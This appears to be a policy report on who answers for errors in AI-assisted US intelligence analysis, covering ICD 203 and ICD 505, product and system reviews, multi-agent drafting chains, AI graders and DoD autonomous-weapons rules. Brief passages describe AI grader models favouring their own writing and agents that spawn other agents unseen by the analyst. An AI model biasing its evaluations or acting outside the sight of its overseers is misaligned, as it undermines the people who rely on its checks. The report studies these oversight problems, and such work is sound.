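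### Reasoning that the analyst cannot inspect

An analyst can ask a model why it gave an answer, but its explanation may not match how it produced the answer. Human colleagues do not always know why they reached a view either. Unlike a model, however, they have reputations to protect and are personally accountable for their mistakes.

One proposed solution is to record more of the work. The Cipher Brief's article on replacing the intelligence cycle points out that finished papers usually leave out the alternatives an analyst considered and the biases they weighed in their sources. It argues that AI tools can execute and record each step, so agencies could deliver a searchable, auditable log instead of only a summary. Such a log would help an analyst discover that a model never opened a report, but it would be less help in discovering why a model that did open the report gave it so little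 weight.

More explanation can also make misplaced trust more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic explanations had this effect, as did explanations that demanded a lot of mental effort. The most effective designs led people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. For example, a tool might show the twelve reports first and reveal its own answer only after the analyst has written one.

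Analysts usually need to check a model's result, not its reasoning. An analyst can test the claim that a port is closed against a satellite image, however the model arrived at it. This works for facts and for judgments that rest on visible evidence. When only the model can support a claim, the analyst cannot check it this way, and responsibility should lie mainly with the people who tested the model and approved it for that kind of question.

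### Who else should answer for an error

Unless responsibility is shared, the blame tends to fall on the analyst, whose name is on the product and whose approval is easy to find in the records. The people who set the deadline or configured the model may be much harder to identify, even if they had more control over the result.

ODNI gave some of those people duties of their own.

| Who | Duty under ICD 505 | Example of an error they could prevent |
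|---|---|---|
| People who design and deploy the AI | Enable staff to meet the analytic standards | The tool drops caveats from source reports |
| The agency's chief AI officer | Oversee AI systems throughout their life | A system stays in use despite a known fault |
| The head of the agency | Have a process to approve AI for each use, test it for unexpected changes, and ensure staff have the skills | An update makes a reliable translation tool worse |
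| The analyst | Understand the appropriate use of a system and keep to it | A model for press articles summarises human-source reports |

Each agency must also have a process for "identifying accountability for" unexpected, inaccurate or unintentionally biased AI output. This process would be unnecessary if the analyst were always accountable, so ODNI seems to have accepted that someone else may be accountable for a machine's mistake, even though the rule about IC personnel does not specify who. As part of the same process, the agency must tell users how to give feedback on an AI system's performance. An analyst who reports a fault has a strong defence if the agency leaves the tool unchanged and the fault later causes an error.

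ICD 505 gives line managers no duties beyond those of all IC personnel, although they set deadlines, decide how many products a team must deliver and approve the text. An agency could require whoever assigns AI-assisted work to allow time for a stated minimum of checking. It would also need to require reviewers to ask which parts of a draft came from a model and how the analyst checked them, since a reviewer who sees only the finished text is likely to miss the same errors as the analyst.

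When several people share responsibility for a judgment, each can point to the others, and a reader who wants an explanation may not get one. Agencies can avoid this by separating the duty to explain a product from the blame for its errors. One named person, normally the analyst, should be able to explain the product to its readers. After an error, the agency should work out who could reasonably have prevented it. The analyst would answer for checks they had the time and access to make, and managers and technical staff would answer for conditions that made checking impossible.

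### A product with no analyst

Politico described the CIA's AI-generated report as the agency's first "autonomous" one, according to Liberty Nation's *CIA Boasts an Intelligence Report Has Been Written by AI*. If a product really is autonomous, no analyst issued the judgment, so the first premise of the argument for holding the analyst responsible is false.

In a hypothetical case, a classifier finds a destroyer's berth empty, software sends out the sentence "The destroyer has left port", and a fleet commander moves two ships in response. In fact, tugs have moved the destroyer to a covered dry dock nearby. IC personnel are still accountable under ICD 505, but the directive doesn't specify which of them.

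The official who decided that such alerts could go out without review had the most control. That official could have required a person to look at any alert about a major warship, or limited the system to harbours where it had done well in tests. The argument works again if it is applied to this official and the whole series of products instead of a single item, because the official issues the series, can explain why it is reliable enough, and can inspect samples and stop it. This official could serve as the accountable human under the 2020 framework, provided that the agency names someone before the first alert goes out.

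This arrangement would not help the commander who calls to ask how the agency knows the destroyer has sailed, because the official can defend the system's general record but has not seen the image. A series of urgent products therefore also needs a duty analyst who can open the image and withdraw the alert.

Responsibility is harder to assign when readers question an AI system directly. The Cipher Brief's article on the speed of intelligence reports that platforms such as OSIRIS are beginning to let policymakers do this, and it describes intelligence as becoming "the environment in which they decide". A White House official who draws a conclusion from a system's answers is usually not part of the IC, so the rule about IC personnel does not make that official responsible for the conclusion. The agency would still be responsible for its system's answers, but nobody there would necessarily know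 what they were unless the system recorded the conversation.

### An analyst running several agents

Under the CIA's plans for AI agents, analysts would become supervisors of software that *CIA Moves to Embed AI Across Intelligence Workflows* calls "digital teams".

Suppose an analyst runs five agents, one each to search, translate, extract facts, write a draft and check it against the tradecraft standards. The extraction agent takes a figure for an army's ammunition stocks from a two-year-old report but omits the date, and the drafting agent presents the figure as current. The checking agent approves the sentence because the report exists and contains the figure. The analyst sees a draft with a valid citation and no flagged errors.

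Small error rates add up along a chain of AI agents. If each of five agents has a 2% chance of introducing a serious error, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five steps are sound is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. An analyst who runs the chain ten times a day should expect about one faulty draft a day. A checking agent can reduce that number, but it will help less if it runs on the same model as the others and misses the same errors.

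When AI agents replace a human team, the analyst alone bears the accountability that five people used to share. The head of a human team is also responsible for work they did not do and could not fully check, but the team's members are accountable too. A translator who makes a mistake can explain it, learn from it, and lose the job if it happens too often.

How much responsibility the analyst bears depends on who set up the chain of agents. An analyst who chose the agents, wrote their instructions and decided that none of them should stop for approval had considerable control, much more than one who pressed a button in a system the agency had configured. ICD 505 is little help because it requires staff to understand the appropriate use of each AI "instance" they interact with. If an agent starts other agents, the analyst may never interact with them or know that they exist.

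For the analyst to have real control, the chain should pause where a mistake would spread, such as between extracting facts and drafting. The analyst could then check a short list of facts and dates against the original reports, which is much easier than finding a missing date in finished prose. The system should also record which agent produced each fact, so that the analyst can trace an error and the technical staff can fix the agent.

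### An analyst overruled by a manager

In the last case, an analyst and a manager disagree about a model's estimate. The model estimates a 70% chance that a ceasefire will last until the end of the year. The analyst reads the reports, concludes that the chance is only about 35%, and changes "likely" to "unlikely" in the paper. The manager prefers the model's answer, changes the word back and releases the paper.

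The analyst has done what ICD 505 allows by reviewing and rejecting the model's finding. But the manager is also "IC personnel" and has the same power to reject or replace a finding. The directive does not settle whose rejection prevails, so that depends on the ordinary chain of command. By restoring the model's answer, the manager becomes the one who issues the judgment and has to be able to defend it. It would be unfair to hold the analyst responsible for a conclusion they tried to remove.

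The manager may still be right. Analysts can dismiss good advice because it came from a machine, or because it contradicts something they have written for years. Giving them a veto over every model would protect their mistakes as well as their independence. Whether the change is justified depends on the manager's reason. If the manager says the analyst overlooked two reports of troop withdrawals, the analyst can respond to that evidence. Saying that the model is usually right is a good reason only if the agency has tested the model on similar questions, which is unlikely for ceasefires. If the manager prefers the model's answer because the administration helped negotiate the ceasefire, the change breaks ICD 203's rule on political independence, and the analyst can take the matter to the official who handles such complaints.

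ICD 505 gives the analyst another way to object, because it requires agencies to tell AI users how to report concerns about civil liberties, unintended bias in AI output "or other matters" to the appropriate oversight office. A manager's habit of accepting a model's answers without giving reasons could count as one of these other matters. A single disagreement about a ceasefire probably should not, because an oversight office can judge the evidence no better than the manager can.

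A short record would prevent most later arguments about responsibility. It should give the analyst's and the model's estimates, the manager's reason for choosing between them, and the name of the person who made the final decision. If the ceasefire collapses in October, investigators could see that the analyst had warned of it. If it holds, that single case would give the manager very weak evidence for trusting the model a little more next time. ICD 505 does not require such a record, nor does it give analysts the right to remove their names from a paper after a manager reverses its main judgment.

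## Checking products against the standards

If a manager restores a model's answer in a paper, the analyst can argue that the paper now breaks the analytic standards. Whether the argument succeeds depends on who reads the paper and what they look for. Reviewers under ICD 203 check finished products, while those under ICD 505 check AI systems. ODNI signed the directives ten years apart, and neither requires the two groups of reviewers to share their findings.

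### How reviewers evaluate finished products

ODNI requires each agency to evaluate its own products, using the analytic standards as the core criteria, and to report on the programme every year. ODNI's deputy director for mission integration runs a second programme across the whole IC. Each year the deputy director's office chooses regions or subjects to review, sends rating criteria to the agencies, and reports its findings to Congress and the agencies concerned. It also selects good products for use in training.

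The reviews are better suited to training analysts than to correcting products. ICD 203 directs agencies to use the results to improve training, but it has no procedure for recalling a product that scores badly or for warning the people who read it. Reviewers also see only a sample. An agency that evaluates 200 of its 4,000 products a year covers 5% of them. If AI helps its analysts write twice as many and the review team stays the same size, the share falls to 2.5%.

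The analytic ombuds handles analysts' complaints about bias, political pressure or poor application of the standards. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the chief of ODNI's Analytic Integrity and Standards Group also used to serve as ombuds. A later amendment to ICD 203 separated the two jobs. The ombuds is a senior executive who holds no other position in ODNI and operates independently, but still reports to the deputy director who runs the product reviews.

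An analyst outside ODNI must exhaust their own agency's complaints procedure before going to the ombuds, unless they believe that procedure would not keep their name confidential. The ombuds can counsel the analyst, arbitrate, make recommendations and open an inquiry, but has no power under ICD 203 to change or withdraw a product. The ombuds can also take up concerns that involve several agencies. This would be useful if analysts in three agencies noticed the same slant in drafts from a model they all used, since each agency might otherwise treat it as a local problem.

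Confidential complaints help only if analysts dare to make them. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and withdrawn security clearances are teaching intelligence staff that only silence will protect their jobs. A survey could pick up some of what people are afraid to report individually. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) proposed that every agency survey its staff about analytic objectivity each year and send the results to Congress.

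### How agencies review AI systems

ODNI built oversight of AI around chief AI officers. Each agency has one, the IC as a whole has another, and they meet in a council. The table lists their main instruments.

| Check | What ICD 505 requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model registry | Agencies enter every AI model in a central inventory | The IC's chief AI officer decides what an entry contains |
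| Audit | Agencies periodically audit their AI for performance and compliance | Each agency audits itself and sets the interval |
| Waiver | An agency that sets aside a minimum risk practice reports it within three days | The agency grants its own waivers |
| Misuse report | Agencies have procedures for reporting misuse, anonymously where appropriate | Someone has to notice the misuse |
| Notice of changes | Agencies give 30 days' warning of planned changes that could seriously harm another agency's work | Small changes in a model's behaviour may not qualify |

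Much of this depends on the IC's chief AI officer, who receives the waivers and designates the registry. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported in July that Avril Haines, the Director who signed ICD 505, had designated one, but that it was unclear whether anyone still held the role. If nobody does, an agency can still audit its own systems, but the waivers it reports may go unread.

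A duty to audit also does not guarantee good audits. Intelligence agencies have had to produce audited financial statements every year since 2014, and only one has ever received a clean opinion, according to a House bill that Federal News Network described. Methods for auditing language models are far less established than those for auditing finances, and ICD 505 does not define what an audit must test.

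The system reviewers may also know little about analysis. ODNI expects an agency's chief AI officer to have technical expertise, insight into the agency's AI, and an understanding of civil liberties and unintended bias, but it does not list knowledge of the analytic standards. On analytic bias, ICD 505 refers readers to ICD 203. The two kinds of review have one small connection, because a senior official from the mission integration office, which runs the product reviews, advises the chief AI officers' council.

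### Problems that neither review is likely to find

An analyst might paste unclassified press articles into an AI tool that the agency has never approved, check the result carefully and write an excellent paper. Product reviewers will give the paper high marks because it has everything they look for. System reviewers will never see the tool because it isn't in the registry. If it is a free public chatbot, most of ICD 505 doesn't apply to it. This paper may do no harm, but the agency learns nothing about a tool that its analysts have started to rely on, and the next user may be less careful.

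In the opposite case, which does more damage, an approved summarising model passes its audit with 98% accuracy but drops an important caveat from the other 2% of summaries. If the agency issues 5,000 products a year that use the model, about 100 of them will contain the fault. Reviewers who evaluate 50 of the 5,000 should expect to find the fault about once, and have only about a one-in-four chance of finding it more than once. A reviewer who sees it once will reasonably blame a careless analyst and recommend more training. Even that assumes the reviewer compares the product with the original report, because a missing caveat can't be detected from the product alone.

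Agencies could close much of this gap with little effort by recording the model and version behind each product they evaluate. The chief AI officer could then sort the product scores by tool, and reviewers could examine products more closely when they came from a model that had done badly in tests. Such a rule would fit naturally in ICD 505's process for responding to inaccurate AI output, since that process already covers user feedback.

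### How consistently people apply the standards

Both kinds of review assume that people can tell whether a product meets the standards. *Better Together*, a 2019 paper by Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues, tested this assumption. Fifteen raters used a scoring guide based on ICD 203 to judge the reasoning in 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Although the raters had been trained and had practised scoring to a common level, their individual ratings were unreliable. Averaging several raters' scores raised reliability to between good and excellent, and the researchers recommended using at least three raters for each product.

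Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports, as opposed to differences between raters. The effect of pooling follows from a standard formula. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the average of k similar raters has reliability

> R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.4, for example, averaging the scores of three raters raises it to about 0.67, five to 0.77 and ten to 0.87. Averaging helps because one rater's harshness partly cancels out another's leniency, and most of the gain comes from the first few raters added.

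Pooling ratings cannot remove a mistake that all the raters share. If none of them opens the source reports, ten raters will miss an invented caveat just as one would. Marcoci and colleagues also expected real products to be harder to judge than their invented cases, so three raters is best read as a minimum. The need for several raters is a serious practical problem for an agency that wants to know whether AI has made its products better or worse, because scores from a single reviewer per paper would be too noisy to show a small change in quality.

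### Scoring AI systems with the analytic standards

Standards for good analysis might also describe a good analytic tool. In 2021, Erik Blasch, James Sung and Tao Nguyen developed the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), which turns ICD 203's tradecraft standards into a checklist that developers and users rate an AI system with. For example, a system scores well on sourcing if it shows where its output came from, and on uncertainty if it shows how certain its output is.

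Pouria Salehi and colleagues later tested the scorecard on 177 professionals. They built two tools, one to help verify identities at a security checkpoint and one to summarise text for an investigative report. They designed one version of each tool to score well on MAST and another to score badly. Participants generally gave the better-designed versions higher MAST ratings, and people who rated a tool highly also tended to trust it. But the researchers warned that higher ratings might not mean people and the tool performed better together.

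That caution matters more than the correlation, because displaying sources and a confidence figure can make a tool seem careful, and users may then trust it whether or not the sources support the text. An agency that bought tools on MAST scores alone could end up with ones that users trust more than they should. The scorecard is more useful as a list of features to require from developers, alongside a separate measure of how many errors users make with the tool.

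An Air Force intelligence staff has since raised the question for language models. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* asks how to verify that a model is objective and independent of political consideration, and that its output can be traced to sources. It gives no results. The concern is that a model may give different answers to identical inputs or invent a source, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did either.

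The three properties need different tests. Traceability is the easiest to test, because people can check a sample of sentences against the cited reports. For political independence, a tester could give the model the same evidence twice, saying in one prompt that the president favours a treaty and in the other that he opposes it. If the model's estimate of the other side's compliance changes, the president's position has influenced the judgment. Objectivity is the hardest to test, because the assumptions a model lists may not be the ones that produced its answer. Good results would show only how the model behaves on average, so they could not show that any single product meets the standards.

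### Using models to check drafts

IARPA, the IC's research agency, opened its REASON programme to proposals in 2023. The programme aims to build software that finds further evidence relevant to the argument in an analyst's draft and points out strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning. The analyst would decide what to change. The CIA's planned AI coworkers would do something similar when they compare drafts with tradecraft standards.

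Commenting is safer than grading because an analyst can ignore a bad comment with little harm, while a bad grade could affect a promotion or let a weak paper through. A comment such as "report 0212 contradicts this paragraph" is also easy to verify. The main risk is that analysts will start to treat a lack of comments as approval.

Research on using models as graders has had mixed results. In *JudgeBench* (2025), Sijun Tan and colleagues had models pick the correct one of two answers to hard questions. Many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than chance. OpenAI's *HealthBench*, also from 2025, graded medical conversations against thousands of specific criteria written by doctors. When grading against these criteria, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another.

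These models are now well out of date, and current ones would score higher, but the difference between the tasks is likely to persist. Even simple software can check whether a draft puts a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Judging whether the draft's main assumption is reasonable requires knowledge of the subject, and a grader that could not have answered the original question may be unable to recognise a wrong answer.

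AI graders can also favour their own writing. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often recognise their own text, and that the better a model was at recognising it, the more it favoured it. An agency that uses one model to both draft and grade papers should therefore check whether the model grades human-written papers too low.

To test a model that grades products, an agency would need products that several people had scored independently. It would compare the model's scores with the average of theirs, because agreement with one unreliable rater proves little. It would then plant faults in good papers, such as an altered source descriptor or a missing alternative, and count how many the model caught. A model that gives the same score every time would look more reliable than any human panel, but it could be consistently wrong.

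### Why a compliant product can be wrong

This invented paragraph would satisfy most reviewers:

> The brigade will probably stay in its barracks until June. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because two human sources independently reported it. We assume that nobody has deceived them. If someone has, the exercise planned for May could be cover for an attack. We would revise our judgment if the brigade received large fuel deliveries.

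It uses an official likelihood term, keeps confidence in a separate sentence, states its main assumption, offers an alternative and names an indicator. It is still wrong if both sources heard the story from the same officer, whose superiors had told him to spread it. A reviewer could not tell this from the text alone and would have to open the two reports, and might have to ask the people who run the sources.

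A sound judgment can turn out wrong by chance. One of the tradecraft standards concerns accuracy, but ICD 203 notes that people can assess accuracy only once they have all the necessary information, which may be years later or never. Until then, reviewers can check only whether a judgment is worded clearly enough to be proved right or wrong. Marcoci and colleagues left open whether reports that follow the standards predict events better than those that do not.

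Language models make it even harder to judge an analyst's reasoning from the finished paper. When a person had to write every word, a thoughtful alternative hypothesis was fair evidence that someone had considered alternatives. A model can add one in seconds, together with an assumption and two indicators, so reviewers can infer much less from them about the work behind the paper. Reviewers could respond by examining fewer products in more depth, reopening the main sources for each one and asking the analyst to explain, without consulting the paper, why the alternative was weaker.

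### The CIA's retractions in 2026

On 20 February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 products that fell short of tradecraft standards and "failed to be independent of political consideration." The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, which the president appoints, had identified them after reviewing hundreds of CIA reports from the past decade. An internal review led by the deputy director, Michael Ellis, agreed. The case is not known to involve AI, but it shows who can decide that a product fails the standards.

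The agency released redacted versions of three of the products. They covered women's role in recruitment for white violent extremism (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), and the economic effects of contraceptive shortages during the pandemic (2020). Ratcliffe said there was "absolutely no room for bias" in the agency's work and that it had a responsibility to correct the record.

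In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile (2026) argues that the retractions were themselves political. He cites reports that former officials had read the three papers and found no bias or poor tradecraft, only topics that reflected the priorities of earlier administrations. He defends the 2021 paper in particular. It named groups that the first Trump administration's counterterrorism strategy had also named. Its warning about women in propaganda and recruitment anticipated the case of Dallas Humber, who received a 30-year prison sentence in 2025 for her part in the Terrorgram network. Stabile also points out that the advisory board includes political allies of the president, such as former congressman Devin Nunes.

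There is a reasonable case for an outside review, because analysts and their supervisors may share assumptions that none of them notices, and an agency that reviews its own work has little reason to look for them. ICD 203 forbids shaping analysis to support a policy viewpoint, whichever party holds it. Humber's conviction does not settle the matter, because a paper can be right about a trend and still be badly argued.

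The public evidence for the CIA's decision is thin. In its announcement, the agency did not explain which standard each product had failed, quote a faulty passage, or mention any role for ODNI's product reviewers or the ombuds. The choice of a topic is weak evidence of bias, since analysts are supposed to write about what policymakers care about. The contraception paper appeared in July 2020, during President Trump's first term, when Ratcliffe himself was Director of National Intelligence. The CIA also judged the three papers against "the President's expectations" of independence, an odd test for a standard meant to protect analysis from political preference. Publishing the internal review's scores, even in redacted form, would let outsiders judge the decision.

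The same dispute has arisen over older work. Wiggins (2025) describes an internal CIA tradecraft review, released in July 2025, of the IC's assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The CIA director said that agency heads at the time had created "a politically charged environment" that led to an unusual analytic process. The assessment's principal author, now retired, replied that no one higher up had interfered with the findings on Russia and that the review was a political move to placate the president.

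Each side accuses the other of politicisation and appeals to the same standards. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, set up a task force in 2025 with the stated aim of removing politics from the agencies, and critics called it a tool for partisan attacks. Stewart and Landay (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Trump's spy chief Gabbard winds down intelligence task force* that she confirmed that she had wound it down ten days before the CIA's announcement. Curlee and Feinberg (2026) argue in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* that ODNI itself has lost analytic rigour and political neutrality. If they are right, the office that reviews other agencies' products is less able to judge them impartially.

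Such decisions would still be political if checking were automated. Someone has to write the instructions that define advocacy for the model, and changing them would affect every draft at once. An official who wanted fewer papers on a subject could have the checker flag drafts before they were finished, rather than retract papers later, and few people would know why the drafts were flagged.

### What is in force in December 2026

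ICD 203 is in force. The status of ICD 505 is more complicated, because the White House has rescinded the 2024 memorandum it relies on and, apparently, the companion framework. ODNI amended ICD 505 in 2025, before this happened, so the text still cites both documents. It also still refers to chief AI officers under President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had already revoked on his first day back in office.

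The directive should remain in force, because ODNI issued it under the National Security Act and other laws and orders, not under the 2024 memorandum. Some of its provisions are affected more than others.

| Provision of ICD 505 | Link to the rescinded documents | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers, registry, audits, misuse reports | None | In force |
| Impact assessments | Must be consistent with both documents and with ODNI's civil liberties guidance | Uncertain, though the civil liberties guidance may still apply |
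| IC-wide risk management framework | Takes its minimum content from both documents | Uncertain until ODNI or the White House replaces that content |
| Waivers | Apply to the minimum practices in that framework | In force, but with possibly little left to waive |

The White House ordered agencies to bring their policies into line with its own memorandum. That order weakens the argument that ICD 505 copied the restrictions into IC policy in January 2025 and that they remain there until the Director removes them. The IC's chief AI officer has separate authority to add restrictions to the framework and could use it to keep the worthwhile ones.

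The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for classified networks, were due to deliver the replacement policy by 3 September. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. The White House wanted the policy to match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules mostly concern AI that affects people's rights or safety, so a close copy might lack the 2024 framework's presumption that using AI alone to produce finished intelligence is high-impact. By 3 October, the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence were also to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, which could supply the content that ICD 505's audits lack.

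*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* presents two former officials' assessments of the memorandum. Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, sees more continuity with the Biden policy than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to keep its promises on accountability. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, considers the new standard of assurance precise but "only as good as the means to verify it". He wants Congress to write the main elements into law and fund independent evaluation.

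No inspector general appears to have published an audit of how AI affects analytic products. Federal News Network reported that the House Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would give the IC's inspector general law enforcement powers and create the post of IC chief AI officer by statute.

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its own bill by 14 votes to 3 in May. According to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the bill would require the IC's chief AI officer to review how agencies label intelligence that AI has generated or modified. The Director would have to issue guidance on AI agents and report novel uses of AI to Congress before agencies deployed them. Another section would abolish the statutory office of IC chief data officer, who is responsible under ICD 505 for setting minimum standards for documenting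 training data.

Section 603 would affect analysts most, because it would write most of ICD 203 into law for all-source products. The text published by the U.S. Congress uses "shall" for the tradecraft standards, where the directive mostly uses "should". Products would also need a separate section explaining their tradecraft on sources, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives and changes in judgment. Items under 300 words and those written for the President's Daily Brief would be exempt. Reviewers would find such a section convenient, but a language model could write a plausible one for almost any paper.

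The same section would require agencies to develop measures of how well they follow the standards and to use those measures to evaluate individual performance. If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.4, as in the earlier illustration, raters would account for more than half of the variation between two analysts' scores on one paper each. An agency would need several raters and several papers per analyst before it could fairly use the scores in career decisions.

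## How concrete the rules are beside military guidance

The Senate bill would change the rule that an analytic product "should" assess plausible alternatives to say that it "shall". The rule would be stricter but no clearer, because analysts would still have to decide how many alternatives to assess and how thoroughly. The Defense Department has had a similar problem since 2012, when it first issued a policy on human judgment and autonomous weapons.

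### Six questions for any rule

A rule is concrete if someone who wants to follow it knows what to do, and someone else can check whether they did it. Six questions test this:

- Who must act?
- What must they do?
- When must they do it?
- How much is enough?
- Where does anyone record it?
- What follows a breach?

A speed limit answers all six questions. Drivers must stay at or below 30 miles an hour whenever they are on the road, a camera records their speed, and speeding brings a fine. "Drive carefully" answers little more than who must act and when. But concrete rules are not always better, since someone who drives at 29 miles an hour through thick fog obeys the speed limit and may still kill a pedestrian.

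### The intelligence rules

ICD 203's clause on likelihood terms does well on this test. A product that expresses likelihood must use one of two fixed sets of terms with numerical ranges, and a reviewer can check this in seconds. The clause places the requirement on the product rather than the analyst, but agency heads must ensure that products apply the standards, so someone is answerable even if software wrote the product. A breach has mild consequences, usually a poor rating and perhaps more training. The clause also covers only the choice of words, so an analyst who copies 0.60 from an untested model and writes "likely" has complied with it.

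The rules on citing AI in ICS 206-01 are nearly as concrete. The analyst records details such as the tool, its version and the prompt in an endnote. But the rules don't set a standard for how good the tool has to be, so an analyst could correctly cite a classifier that misses half of all missile launchers.

ICD 505 is vaguer. It states that all IC personnel remain responsible for analysis derived from AI, but not what they must do to meet that responsibility. Its notification clause calls for informing the recipients of AI-influenced data, but doesn't specify who must do this or define "substantially influenced".

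The 2020 framework's provision on human accountability is the least concrete of the four. An agency must determine who is accountable for an AI system, but the framework sets no deadline, provides no scale for rating the risk that determines how much a person is involved, and specifies no consequence if an agency names no one.

### The Pentagon's AI principles and its weapons directive

The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Under the first, personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. This covers the department's intelligence analysts but doesn't define an appropriate level. An officer could skim a machine's summary for a minute or check it for an hour and claim to have met the standard either way. The principle on reliability is easier to check, because it requires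 AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) applies the idea of appropriate judgment to weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires designers of both kinds to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

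The directive does not define that phrase either, and there is a good reason for flexibility, because one fixed rule would be too strict for some weapons or too loose for others. An anti-ship missile flying at the speed of sound covers ten kilometres in about 30 seconds. If a ship's defensive gun has to stop several such missiles, an officer may have no time to approve each shot, so the important judgment is whether to switch the gun to automatic. Operators of a drone that searches a town for hours, however, have time to look at each target.

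The department makes up for the vague phrase with a detailed procedure. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons at each of two stages, before formal development and before operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

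The officials must verify seven conditions at each stage. Before fielding, for example, they must verify that someone has demonstrated that the controls, doctrine and training let people exercise appropriate judgment. They must also verify that there are realistic tests, a system for monitoring changes that could cause failures, and a completed legal review. The department may not field the weapon without their approval. Separately, the armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment with the system, which is the closest the directive comes to checking the operators themselves.

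The procedure exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. A legislative provision in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires notice of such waivers.

The directive also counts some weapons as semi-autonomous because of how people use them. A homing missile that finds its target after launch can qualify if tactics and procedures make it very likely that only the chosen target will be in its view. The same missile fired into a crowded harbour might home in on a different ship.

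Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not disclose whether any weapon had gone through one. Breaking Defense found that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the process, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. The revision therefore made the steps more concrete without specifying more precisely how much human judgment is required.

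### Changes to the military rules in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, set out plans for an "AI-first warfighting force". Intelligence was one of three areas of focus, according to Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”*. Human Rights Watch concluded in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that Hegseth's memorandum had "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement for operators of autonomous weapons.

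Later evidence suggests that the requirement remained in place. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still dated the directive's latest update to January 2023. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reporting on a Senate committee's work in June, described the requirement as already established in the directive. Human Rights Watch may still be right about the memorandum's practical effect, since pressure to adopt AI quickly can shorten reviews even if the rules don't change.

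The White House memorandum of 5 June ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to its policy.

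The June memorandum makes "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" accountable for how their organisations use AI. This wording is more specific than ICD 505's "IC personnel", but the obligations are different. These leaders must ensure that nobody uses AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and that its use respects civil liberties. A commander who relied on a badly mistaken threat assessment would not have breached any of these obligations.

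The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. A future defence secretary could then no longer drop the requirement by memorandum. But according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill does not detail what human judgment would look like, so the requirement would be no more concrete than it is now.

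### Instructions for staff and intelligence work

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it does not cover a language model that summarises threat reports for a commander's staff. The department is also not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The detailed procedure for approving weapons therefore has little to do with the AI tools that most officers use, which fall under the 2020 principles, joint doctrine and instructions from each armed service.

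Joint doctrine, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff publish for all the services, has sometimes been more specific than ICD 203. The 2013 edition of Joint Publication 2-0, on intelligence, had a table describing three levels of analytic confidence. High confidence meant well-corroborated information from proven sources and few assumptions, while low confidence meant uncorroborated information and many assumptions. However, the table also assigned likelihood words to these levels, such as "likely" to moderate confidence, although ICD 203 keeps likelihood and confidence separate. A new edition replaced the 2013 edition in 2022, but officers who trained with the old table may still read "likely" as a description of how strong the evidence is.

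The U.S. Army gives the clearest instructions on using language models. Its *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) went to commands across the service, including the Intelligence and Security Command. It makes users responsible for "products and decisions made with the assistance of" generative AI, but not inherently for the tool's output. If a model invents a tank battalion and an officer includes it in a briefing, the officer is therefore at fault for including it but not for the model's error.

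Army users should "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use" and label any document created "in whole or in part" with generative AI. Developers should make it easy to see which systems rely on generative AI and let users accept or reject what it produces. Commands must identify who develops, owns and uses their tools. In later guidance, the U.S. Army (2025) required annual training in records management and told staff to develop an awareness of responsible AI use.

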